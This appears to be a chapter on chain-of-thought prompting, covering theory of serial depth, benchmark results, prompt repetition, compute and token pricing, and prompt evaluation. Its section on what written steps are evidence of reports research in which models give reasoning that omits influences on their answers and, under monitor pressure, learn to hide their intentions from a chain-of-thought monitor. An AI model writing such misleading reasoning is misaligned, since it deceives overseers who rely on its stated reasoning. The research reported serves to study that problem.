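A model that writes the position after each swap produces 1, 1, 3, 2, 1. To write the 3, it needs only the previous digit, which is now part of its input, and the swap of cups 1 and 3. No token requires more than one update, however long the list of swaps is. Without written steps, a computation can pass through at most 32 layers in sequence. Writing five digits in turn raises that limit to 5 × 32, or 160. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this limit the model's effective depth, and it grows in proportion to the number of tokens written.

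Real models need to write out steps on much shorter problems than the arithmetic suggests. *MET-Bench* (Cohen and Mooney, 2025) gave models the cup game as text, with ten swaps. Seven models that answered directly, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored between 30.8% and 35.0%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Adding five solved examples, which don't work through any of the new swaps, left scores close to chance. When the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking instead, several models scored nearly 100%.

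Where the model writes its steps also matters. In *Statler*, Yoneda, Fang and colleagues (2023) had a GPT-3 model play the game, with 30 solved examples in each prompt. They compared giving only the final position, listing every position after reading all the swaps, and giving the position immediately after each swap. Writing each position next to its swap worked best, and its advantage grew with the number of swaps. Listing the positions afterwards allows as many written steps, so serial computation can't explain why it did worse. Updating a position was probably easier when the model did not have to search back through the list for the next swap.

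### What the theorems prove

Several groups have turned this argument into theorems about constant-depth transformers, whose number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. Feng and colleagues studied arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, using remainders after division by a prime to keep the numbers small. They proved that, under a standard conjecture, a transformer with any fixed number of layers cannot solve these problems directly once they are long enough, unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's length. A small transformer that writes out its working can solve expressions of any given length with five layers, and the equations with four.

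The conjecture is that some problems in a class called NC¹ are outside a class called TC⁰. Both classes are defined by circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, and one pass through a constant-depth transformer can compute only what those circuits can. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length, as the number of rounds does when merging swaps.

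Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the number of written steps changes what a constant-depth transformer can do:

| Steps written for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more at best, but not whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
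| About *n* | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can, including tracking five objects through swaps |
| A power of *n* | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Some of these limits also rest on unproved conjectures. The abilities in the last two rows were shown for models with an idealised form of attention and small changes to the standard architecture. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a few words of reasoning on a very long problem may add nothing.

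*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits, as real hardware does. Without steps, such a transformer can't tell whether a long enough string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. With *T* steps, it can reproduce any circuit that has *T* gates. It looks up each gate's inputs among the earlier tokens and writes the gate's output as one new token. The proof allows a different network for each input length, which makes it weaker than a proof for one network that handles all lengths.

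Tracking three cups is an easy case for these theorems. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, notes that some tracking problems have shortcuts of fixed depth, and the three-cup problem is one of them. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking becomes as hard as any problem in NC¹ once there are five objects.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine rearrangements of five items. Without steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing, while models that wrote steps could solve the task. Training on written steps gives a model extra information as well as extra computation. To separate the two, the researchers trained other models to predict the intermediate results without feeding those results back in as input. These models still did no better than guessing, which is strong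 evidence that the gain came from feeding the results back in.

### How trained models compare with the theory

The theorems establish what some setting of the weights could compute, but training may never find that setting. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts tracking problems into four levels, using variables in a computer program as examples. At the easiest level, the program sets a variable once and never changes it. At the second level, it can overwrite a variable, and at the third, it can also update a variable from its old value, such as by adding 5 to *x*. At the hardest level, variables can also exchange values. In theory, a transformer can handle the easiest level at any length, yet transformers trained directly on such problems failed on sequences longer than those in training. Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models did well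 on the two easiest levels but got worse on the harder ones as sequences grew, with scores near zero on the hardest problems.

The theorems don't explain why models fail on short problems either. Lee tested Qwen3.8-27B on sequences of rearrangements of five items. On sequences of only two events, it got 3 of 100 right without visible reasoning and 96 of 100 when it wrote out steps. Tracking two events can't have required more layers than the model has. Without steps, it had typically copied the latest event as if it were the new state, so writing out steps helped partly by replacing this faulty method.

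Written steps also become less reliable as sequences get longer. The same model got every sequence right at 8, 16 and 32 events, but tracked the whole sequence correctly in 23 of 25 cases at 64 events and 1 of 4 at 256. If each step is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a chain of *n* steps is right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99.9% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 steps has about a 90% chance of being right, and a chain of 1,000 has about a 37% chance.

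Lee then gave ten models documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Only three of the ten solved all five documents by reasoning alone. In a separate test, models only listed the swaps, and an ordinary program applied them. Lee tested seven models both ways at this length, and all seven solved every document when the program applied the swaps. The method is Lee's own, and Lee works for a company, but the result is unsurprising because a program applies the 700th swap as reliably as the first.

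### Length without content

School word problems usually take only a few operations, which should fit within one forward pass, so extra depth is unlikely to be the only reason that writing out steps helps with them. Steps also make the text longer, add facts and intermediate values to it, and follow a format that the model may be imitating.

Extra length alone did not help early models. In a test cited by Li and colleagues, Wei and colleagues had a model write dots instead of reasoning, using as many dots as the reasoning would have needed. The model did no better than when it answered directly. The serial account predicts this, because a dot doesn't carry a result from one pass to the next.

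Writing dots before the answer can still let a model do more calculations in parallel. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) trained small transformers to say whether any three items in a list add up to zero in modular arithmetic. Twelve items can form 220 groups of three, but a model can check many groups at once because no check depends on the result of another. With dots before the answer, a model with 34 million weights reached 100% accuracy on a task it couldn't solve without them.

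The dots helped only after training designed for the purpose, and ordinary step-by-step training data was not enough. Pfau and colleagues show that a transformer with dots remains within TC⁰, even if the number of dots is a power of the input length. They report that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots in other researchers' tests. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks report in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that some newer large models do gain from content-free tokens.

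### Longer and shorter versions of the same reasoning

Content and length are hard to separate in ordinary chains of thought, because harder questions also lead to longer reasoning. To separate them, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models answer the same questions many times, then paired a short answer with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan.

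On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the longer version made almost no difference for 13 reasoning models from various developers, whose accuracy fell by 0.5 points on average. Models in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family gained 1.9 points. Models not trained to reason showed no clear change on MATH-500, but one of them, Mistral 7B, gained 7.9 points on GSM8K. Wang and Reid also had one model label what the extra text did, without being shown which answers were right, and had a second model check the labels. In the DeepSeek family and some of the other reasoning models, checking a result distinguished the pairs in which the longer version won from those in which it lost, while restating or elaborating never did so in any model.

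In their other experiment, they rewrote solutions in a short and a long form with the same calculations, masked the numbers and had models finish from there. Accuracy was usually 1 to 4 points higher with the long form. In a related test, they padded short solutions with fluent text that contained no reasoning. Across six models, the padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Real reasoning of similar length beat the padded text on every model, by 2 to 25 points.

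Wang and Reid conclude that content matters most and that well-written prose adds a little more. They accept that their results don't rule out that extra computation also helps. Most of their comparisons also vary the amount of text around the same reasoning, so they can't show what happens when a model writes no reasoning. In the cup game, content and serial computation work together, because the written digit lengthens the computation by recording where the ball is. A longer sentence about the same digit adds little.

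### Wrong steps in the examples

Li and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, one by Boshi Wang and colleagues and one by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, in which examples with incorrect reasoning steps still improved results. Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that wrong reasoning could work if it was long enough. The wrong steps were in the examples, so these results don't show that format matters more than content in the steps the model writes itself. An example with a mistake still shows that working comes before the answer, and the model's own steps for the new question may be correct.

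The results resemble Min and colleagues' findings with random labels. They don't mean that a model can reason badly about the question it is answering and still be right. Wang and Reid add that lengthening the examples changes what the model writes, and that some of Jin and colleagues' additions, such as a self-check, may have contributed useful content.

Format can't be the whole explanation, because the coin-flip examples that different people wrote for LaMDA all showed their steps but led to very different scores. For the boiler firm, a worked bill with a mistake might still get the model to show its working, but it could also teach the model to round the quarter-hours wrongly, so these studies don't justify careless examples.

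### Linking facts and solving unfamiliar problems

Steps can also bring together facts that seldom appear together in training text. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* describes a theory by Prystawski, Li and Goodman, in which a chain of thought moves from the question to the answer through related pieces of information. Suppose many texts say which river runs through a village, and many others say which sea the river flows into, but hardly any mention the village and the sea together. If the village matters only through its river, then

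$$P(\text{sea} \mid \text{village}) = \sum_{\text{river}} P(\text{sea} \mid \text{river})\, P(\text{river} \mid \text{village})$$

A model that answers directly has to work out the left-hand side with little training text to draw on, but if it names the river first, it can use the two probabilities on the right, which it has had many chances to learn. This would explain gains on questions that need only two steps. It also suggests how steps can do harm, because naming the wrong river leads the model towards the wrong sea. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024) cites evidence that models are greedy reasoners, which tend to follow one path and struggle to explore others.

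Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to new problems. In 2025, Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch in a controlled setting and argued that the gains from chain of thought do not hold on problems unlike those in the training data. Some results from other small models support this. Feng and colleagues reported that their models generalised well to longer inputs, but *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) points out that on arithmetic the models got only from 15 numbers in an expression to 18.

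Results from large models give reason to doubt the stronger version of the claim. Cohen and Mooney believe that their cup game was not in the models' training data, although similar tasks may have been, and several models played it almost perfectly when they wrote out steps. A particular series of ten swaps may be new to a model even if a single swap is familiar, and writing out steps lets the model apply that familiar operation many times in a new order. Steps are less likely to help when the operation itself is unfamiliar. Small models trained on one narrow task have few familiar operations to combine, so models trained on trillions of tokens may not fail in the same way.

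### Repeating the prompt

Part of the benefit of writing steps may come from restating the question. In most language models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. If a prompt lists fifty names and asks for the 25th, the model processes the names before it reaches the question. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried sending the whole prompt twice, so the second copy of the names came after the question. On this task, the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

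The researchers ran 70 tests without reasoning, using seven models on ten tasks and task variants. Repeating the prompt improved results in 47 tests and worsened them in none, counting only differences with a *p*-value below 0.1. If repetition had no effect, about seven tests would pass that threshold by chance, split between gains and losses. Two of the tasks were designed to show the method's strengths, but they account for only 14 tests, so at least 33 of the gains came from standard benchmarks. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length brought no gain, so the improvement came from the repeated words rather than the extra tokens.

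When prompts included an instruction to think step by step, repeating the prompt did better than using it once on 5 tests, did worse on 1 and tied on 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because reasoning often begins by restating the question. Repetition lets the model reread the prompt, but the model still processes both copies before it writes anything, so it can't build on a written result. Repeating the prompt therefore can't replace writing out the positions in the cup game.

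The gains may be smaller on other tasks. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that repetition raised Qwen2.5 3B's average score on seven benchmarks from 66.9% to 68.5%, but lowered its score on MMLU from 62.5% to 60.3%. Leviathan and colleagues also saw smaller gains on multiple-choice tests when the question came before the options. The boiler firm's sorting prompt already puts the rules before the customer's message, so the model can use the rules while it processes the message. The firm could easily try sending the prompt twice on the hundred old messages, but it shouldn't expect a gain as large as the one with the names.

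### What the written steps are evidence of

A chain of thought may not fully explain the model's answer, although people often read it that way. The steps help to produce the answer, but the answer also depends directly on the prompt. Something in the prompt can therefore affect the answer without appearing in the steps. It can also affect which steps the model writes, so that they lead to an answer the model was already likely to give.

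If the correct option in every solved example is A, a model might pick up the pattern, choose A for the next question and write a sensible-looking argument for it. Brauer and colleagues review research on such cases. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into few-shot examples and found that models produced plausible reasoning that never mentioned those features. Arcuschin and colleagues later found signs of after-the-fact justification in comparison questions with no deliberately added bias.

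Even models trained to reason can leave out of their chain of thought something that influenced their answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues put hints into the prompts of reasoning models. When the models used a hint, they disclosed it less than 20% of the time in many settings, though much more often in others. A chain of thought that doesn't mention an influence is therefore weak evidence that the influence was absent.

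Researchers can test how much an answer depends on the written steps by changing those steps. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, inserted errors into them and paraphrased them. If the answer stays the same when the steps are cut short or contain errors, the model may not have needed them. Garcia warned in 2026 that the position of an answer in the altered text can distort such tests.

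Written steps are better evidence of a model's reasoning when the model can't do the task without them. Emmons and colleagues argue that, on such tasks, models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor without significant help. In the cup game, a model that can't follow ten swaps in one pass has to write the positions down, and anyone can check them. But Baker and colleagues found that strong training pressure to satisfy a monitor can teach a model to write reasoning that the monitor accepts while hiding its intentions.

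The boiler firm can find mistakes in a bill by checking the figure in each step against the engineer's note and the charging rules. A stated reason for calling a message Urgent is harder to judge, because the model can usually choose that label without any steps. If the firm suspects that angry customers get faster service, it can rewrite some of their messages in a calm tone without changing the facts, then run them again. If the labels change, tone influenced the answers, even if the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

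## Counting the cost in compute, money and time

Anyone can estimate in advance how much compute or money solved examples or reasoning steps will add to an answer. Both estimates use the number of tokens the model reads and the number it writes, along with the model's size for compute or its price list for money.

### Operations per token

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. For each token, the model multiplies every weight by a number from the layer below and adds the result to a running total. This takes two operations per weight, so a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* operations for each token it reads or writes. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations per token.

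Only the weights a model uses to process a given token count towards *N*. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. GLM-Air, one of the models in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), has 106 billion weights but uses about 12 billion for any one token. It therefore needs about 24 billion operations per token, roughly a ninth of what it would need if it used all its weights.

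The rule leaves out the work of attention, in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, a width of *d* (how many numbers each layer passes on for a token) and *n* earlier tokens, a fuller estimate is

$$\text{operations per token} \approx 2N + 4Ldn$$

A model with 100 billion weights might have 80 layers and a width of 10,240. The second term then adds about 3.3 million operations for every earlier token. After 1,000 tokens it adds less than 2% to the total, after 61,000 it equals the first term, and after a million it is 16 times as large. The simple rule is therefore accurate enough for a few-shot prompt but not for one that contains many long documents. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less computation, so the rule holds for longer prompts.

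Providers differ in whether they charge more per token for long prompts. OpenAI doubles GPT-6 Astra's price per input token once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the same price per token for a 900,000-token request as for a 9,000-token one.

### Why written tokens cost more than read ones

Reading and writing a token take about the same arithmetic, but they use the hardware very differently. Suppose the 100 billion weights take up two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes in total, and the chips holding them can fetch 20,000 gigabytes a second from memory and perform 4,000 trillion operations a second. Fetching all the weights takes 10 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.05 milliseconds. To write a token for a single user, the chips must fetch every weight, so they spend nearly all their time waiting for memory. When they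 read a prompt, they can fetch each weight once and apply it to many tokens. On these figures, reading 200 tokens takes about as long as writing one.

Providers reduce the waste by batching, or writing the next token for many users in one pass, so that the chips fetch the weights once for all of them. But the chips must also store and fetch the intermediate results of each user's conversation, which limits how many users can share a pass. Most of the large developers' text models cost five times as much per token written as per token read.

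Batching lowers the cost per user but doesn't shorten response times. At 10 milliseconds per token, a five-token answer takes 0.05 seconds to generate and a 200-token chain of thought takes 2 seconds. Processing eight more examples in the prompt adds only a few hundredths of a second. The time spent generating extra tokens is why asking for steps noticeably lengthened response times in the Wharton study by Meincke and colleagues.

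### One question at five prices

The table applies these rules to a model with 100 billion active weights. The question has 100 tokens, a direct answer has 5, and a chain of thought has 200, including the final answer. Each solved example therefore has 105 tokens with a direct answer or 300 with a chain of thought. The prices are $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written.

| Prompt | Tokens read | Tokens written | Total tokens | Operations (trillions) | Cost of 1,000 questions |
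|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone, direct answer | 100 | 5 | 105 | 21 | $0.13 |
| Eight plain examples, direct answer | 940 | 5 | 945 | 189 | $0.97 |
| A 10-token request for steps | 110 | 200 | 310 | 62 | $1.11 |
| Eight worked examples | 2,500 | 200 | 2,700 | 540 | $3.50 |
| Eight worked examples, 40 sampled chains | 2,500 | 8,000 | 10,500 | 2,100 | $42.50 |

Asking for steps takes a third of the compute of giving eight plain examples but costs slightly more money, because about two-thirds of its tokens are output tokens, which are priced at five times the rate of input tokens. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines could therefore rank the two prompts differently from someone who pays a provider by the token.

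Sampling 40 chains takes 100 times the compute of a direct answer and costs 340 times as much. It need not take much longer than sampling one chain, since the system can generate all 40 in parallel. Five chains, which usually give most of the gain, would cost $7.50 per 1,000 questions.

The last row also assumes that the system reads the prompt once and shares it among all the chains. With 40 separate requests, the system would read it 40 times, for a total of $140. Sending a prompt twice, as in Leviathan and colleagues' experiments, adds 10 cents per 1,000 questions if the prompt contains only this question.

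### Caching, discounts and current prices

Providers offer prompt caching, which makes it cheaper to reuse a prompt. The system keeps the intermediate results from processing a prompt and loads them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The match must start at the first token because the results for each token depend on everything before it. Changing one word in the first example therefore makes the stored results for all later text unusable. Changing only the question at the end leaves the stored results for the examples usable, which is a good reason to put fixed examples before the question.

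These were the standard prices in autumn 2026, in dollars per million tokens, from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's price list and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*:

| Model | Read | Written | Read from cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
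| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

Anthropic charges 1.25 times the reading price to store the text for five minutes and twice the reading price to store it for an hour. On Claude Haiku 4.5, each reuse then costs a tenth of the reading price. Using the same text twice within five minutes therefore costs 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 times the reading price, compared with 2 times without the cache, so one reuse is enough to recover the cost of storage. Storing the text for an hour takes two reuses to recover the cost, because the total is 2.1 times the reading price after one reuse, compared with 2 without the cache, and 2.2 after two, compared with 3.

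Caching makes examples cheaper relative to steps. At Haiku's prices, which match those in the five-prompt table, the eight plain examples would cost about $0.21 per 1,000 questions instead of $0.97, leaving aside the charge for storage. The eight worked examples would cost $1.34 instead of $3.50. The bare request for steps would still cost $1.11, because caching doesn't lower the price of tokens the model writes. But providers cache only text above a minimum length, so a prompt as short as the boiler firm's may not qualify.

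The cost of written tokens also limits the saving from caching in longer jobs. In Anthropic's example of an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5, the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000. Taking 40,000 of the 50,000 from the cache cuts the reading cost from 25 cents to 7, but writing still costs 37.5 cents, so the total token cost falls by less than a third.

Customers who can wait pay less. Anthropic takes 50% off both reading and writing for batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests together and collects the results later. OpenAI takes 30% off eligible background requests on several models if the customer can wait two hours, and 40% off if they can wait eight. Fast mode on Claude Fable 5.2 is up to 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much. The boiler firm could process the day's bills overnight at half price, but it has to sort messages about gas leaks at once.

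### What reasoning models spend

The 200-token chain of thought in the five-prompt table is typical of grade-school arithmetic with a model from 2022. Reasoning models write far more. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that six models with no tight limit on length averaged from 4,844 tokens per question (Gemini 3 Flash) to 18,099 (Qwen 3.6 Plus). At $5 per million written tokens, 1,000 questions would cost about $24 to $90. At $40 per million, the price of the leading models, they would cost about $194 to $724.

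The range across tasks is wider still. In *AlgoPilot* (2026), GLM-5 wrote an average of 19 tokens when its prompt asked for a direct answer in plain text, while models invited to reason on the same kind of problem averaged 522 to 792. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which Gemini 3.8 Flash, on high effort, used 30,000 to 61,000 thinking tokens in a single call. It reached its 64,000-token limit before finishing its visible answer. At 10 milliseconds per token, 61,000 tokens would take about ten minutes to write.

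Token use also grows faster than the time people need for a task. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that problems that take people ten times as long need roughly 15 times as many reasoning tokens. If that held over a wider range, a problem that took a person 100 times as long would need about 225 times as many tokens.

Most of the cost of using a reasoning model usually comes from text that the user never reads. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), reasoning tokens made up 94.7% of the cost in the median run with reasoning on. Higher effort raises this share. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, it rose from 76.7% on high effort to 85.5% on the next setting up, which means nearly 80% more spending on reasoning if other costs stayed the same. *The Reasoning Tax* also finds that such increases often bring only small gains in accuracy. In the guessing game, the researchers set Gemini to medium effort to stop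 it running out of room, and it still beat the two other models, which ran on high.

GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, from low to max. Effort affects the bill by changing the number of tokens, so users have to measure its cost on their own tasks. The boiler firm's sorting prompt, with its six examples, is roughly 300 tokens long, and using it for 200 messages a day would cost about 6 cents a day at Haiku's prices. If the model used 5,000 thinking tokens per message, those tokens alone would cost $5 a day, or $40 at the prices of the leading models. Lowering the effort could then save the firm most of its bill, while shortening the examples would save almost nothing.

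Cutting off a model's output at a token limit is a riskier way to save. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports that accuracy fell substantially in its six models as the limit tightened, though models that normally wrote less tended to lose less accuracy. A generous limit adds little expense if the model doesn't use it. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 changed almost no answers and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens.

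Token counts don't translate directly into money when models have different prices. In the tests reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (February 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 58 million tokens and GPT-5.2 wrote 130 million, but the same tests cost $2,486 with Claude and $2,304 with GPT-5.2. At $25 per million, Claude's written tokens account for only $1,450. Most of the remaining $1,000 or so was presumably for the tokens it read, which add up quickly when a model works through a task in many calls and rereads the earlier steps each time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) now publishes each model's cost, time and tokens per task, which are more useful to a buyer than the price per token.

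### The falling cost of a given score

Any price worked out today will soon be out of date. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In their analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

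The rate at which costs fall varies with the task and slows with time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games. The cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but at 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge more for a new level of performance before competition removes the premium. They also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier estimate of about 3-fold a year on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and others as high as 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

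People get this saving only if they switch to a cheaper model that reaches the old score. Prices fall much less for those who always use the best model. Anthropic charged $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4, its leading model in mid-2025, and now charges $8 and $40 for Claude Fable 5.2. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the company's own test of professional tasks while writing 22% fewer tokens.

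These trends limit how much effort is worth putting into shortening a prompt to save tokens. If the 13-fold rate held for the task in the five-prompt table, the score that takes 40 chains and $42.50 per 1,000 questions would cost about $3.30 a year later. Replacing the model could then save more money than any change to the prompt.

### What else the same budget buys

A prompt that makes a model write more will often raise its score, but so will many other ways of using the same compute. To show that a technique is a good use of compute, a comparison has to give the alternatives the same amount. Few experiments on prompting do this. For instance, comparing the result of sampling 40 chains with one direct answer shows that the method works, but not that it is a good use of the extra compute.

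Wei and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between adding worked steps to the prompt and using a larger model. On GSM8K, PaLM with 62 billion weights scored 29.9% with eight examples that included worked steps, while PaLM with 540 billion scored 17.9% with eight that gave only answers. Using the token counts in the five-prompt table, the smaller model would need about 335 trillion operations per question and the larger one about 1,020 trillion. The smaller model therefore solved more problems with about a third of the compute. But steps help most on multi-step arithmetic, and on a task where they add nothing, the larger model would probably be the better choice.

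Asking a model for steps costs about nine times as much as asking it for a direct answer. The same money could buy a direct answer from a model whose tokens are up to nine times as expensive. Claude Fable 5.2 costs eight times as much per token as Claude Haiku 4.5. Thinking is always on in Fable 5.2, but if it could answer directly, 1,000 answers would cost $1.00, compared with $1.11 for 1,000 answers with steps from Haiku. With leading models, the choice is often between a small model on high effort and a large one on low effort.

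Another option is to take more samples and vote over them, which can beat a more elaborate method, as it did on AIME 2025 in Wang, Liang and colleagues' test. The samples can also come from different models. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) had four models rate Japanese companies' writing on environmental, social and governance matters. GPT-5.5 with reasoning on cost $0.849 per company, while three models from other developers with reasoning off cost $0.151 combined. The study concludes that the reasoning added little. However, it covers only ten companies and relies on consensus between models, which can agree and still be wrong. Part of the cost difference also comes from the developers' prices. Still, it makes sense to try the cheaper group first when rating thousands of documents.

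Fine-tuning is a one-off expense, so it saves money only if the model is used enough. Suppose $500 of fine-tuning would let a model do without the eight plain examples. Leaving out their 840 tokens saves $0.84 per 1,000 questions, so the training pays for itself after about 600,000 questions. If caching already cuts the price of those tokens to a tenth, breaking even takes about six million. Fine-tuning is also becoming harder to buy, as OpenAI has closed its service to new users, though people can still train open models themselves.

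### The compute-equivalent gain

One attempt to put prompting and training on the same scale comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They studied improvements that developers and users make after a model's main training, including better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten on a quiz are hard to compare, so the researchers asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, or CEG. In principle, it takes four steps:

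1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and measure its score without the technique.
2. Measure its score with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute *C′* that would be needed to reach the second score without the technique.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues used published results rather than running their own experiments. They usually looked for a small model that, using the technique, beat a larger one from the same family. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain. If both models trained on the same amount of text, this ratio equals the ratio of their sizes, since training takes about six operations per weight per training token.

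| Technique | Test | Comparison | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting | Physical common sense; questions in a conversation | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights beats 13 billion with one example or none | About 2 |
| Few-shot prompting | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | GPT-3 with 6.7 billion beats 175 billion with no examples | Over 26 |
| Chain of thought | GSM8K and another set of arithmetic problems | PaLM with 62 billion gains more from steps than from growing to 540 billion | About 9 |
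| Chain of thought | Joining letters taken from several words | PaLM with 8 billion gains more from steps than from growing to 540 billion | Over 67 |

These gains need no extra training, but they make every answer more expensive. Davidson and colleagues estimate that few-shot prompting multiplies the cost of running the model by 5 to 50, based on three cases, and that chain of thought multiplies it by up to 10. The second figure is the ratio of reasoning length to answer length in Wei and colleagues' examples. It excludes the question, which the model has to read either way. In the five-prompt table, asking for steps makes the model write 40 times as many tokens but only triples the compute.

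The CEG does not include this running cost. A technique that made every answer 100 times as expensive would have the same CEG as one that added no expense and reached the same score. This is reasonable for judging whether a model can be made to do something once, which is why Davidson and colleagues use the figures to argue for safety margins. A firm that asks a model a million questions a month also needs to know the running cost.

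The estimates are rough. Google had trained PaLM in three sizes, so comparisons within the family could only give ratios of about 8, 9 or 67. Within both the GPT-3 and PaLM families, every model was trained on the same amount of text. By later standards that was far too little for the largest models, so they were weaker than their training compute would allow. The definition of CEG requires efficient training, and an efficiently trained model might have matched the technique with less compute, which would make the CEG smaller. Davidson and colleagues say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from chain of thought with newer models from 2023.

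The gain also depends on the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting slightly lowered the smallest PaLM's score on GSM8K, so its CEG on that test was below 1, although the same model had a CEG of over 67 at joining letters. A CEG for chain of thought therefore has to be reported with the model and the test.

A bigger difficulty since 2023 is that the calculation needs a score without the technique, and some reasoning models no longer have a setting that provides one. Even where users can turn thinking off, the result may not be a fair baseline, because the developer used training compute to teach the model to think. Adding "think step by step" to such a model's prompt would give a CEG close to 1, but that would measure only the effect of the added words. Researchers can still compare the model's score and cost per question at several effort levels.

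## Testing whether a prompt improved the results

A new prompt can score higher because it works better, by chance, or because the scoring program could extract more of its answers. The boiler firm made a common mistake by using the same hundred old messages to choose its examples, their number and their order. Its prompt therefore partly fits those messages and will probably do worse on next month's.

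A sound comparison of two prompts takes six steps:

1. Fix the scoring rule before running anything. The firm has to decide, for instance, whether "Urgent, please call" counts as "Urgent", and whether missing a gas leak costs more than misfiling an invoice.
2. Write and adjust the prompts on one set of questions, then compare them on another set that has played no part in any choice.
3. Run both prompts on the same test questions, with the same model and settings.
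4. Ask each question several times and average the results.
5. For each prompt, count the answers that the scoring program could not read and the answers that ran into the length limit.
6. Report the difference with a range of uncertainty, the number of questions, the number of prompts tried and the compute each one used.

The scoring rule needs care when another model applies it, because the wording of that model's prompt can affect the scores. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used one model to judge the answers of four others, with five wordings of the judge's instructions. On a reading-comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings, while on a dialogue test the ranking never changed. Rewording the judge's prompt after seeing the results could therefore accidentally change the winner.

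### An old and a new prompt on 200 questions

Suppose an old prompt scores 60% and a new one 67% on the same 200 questions, with one answer to each:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Old prompt wrong | 26 | 54 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | 66 | 200 |

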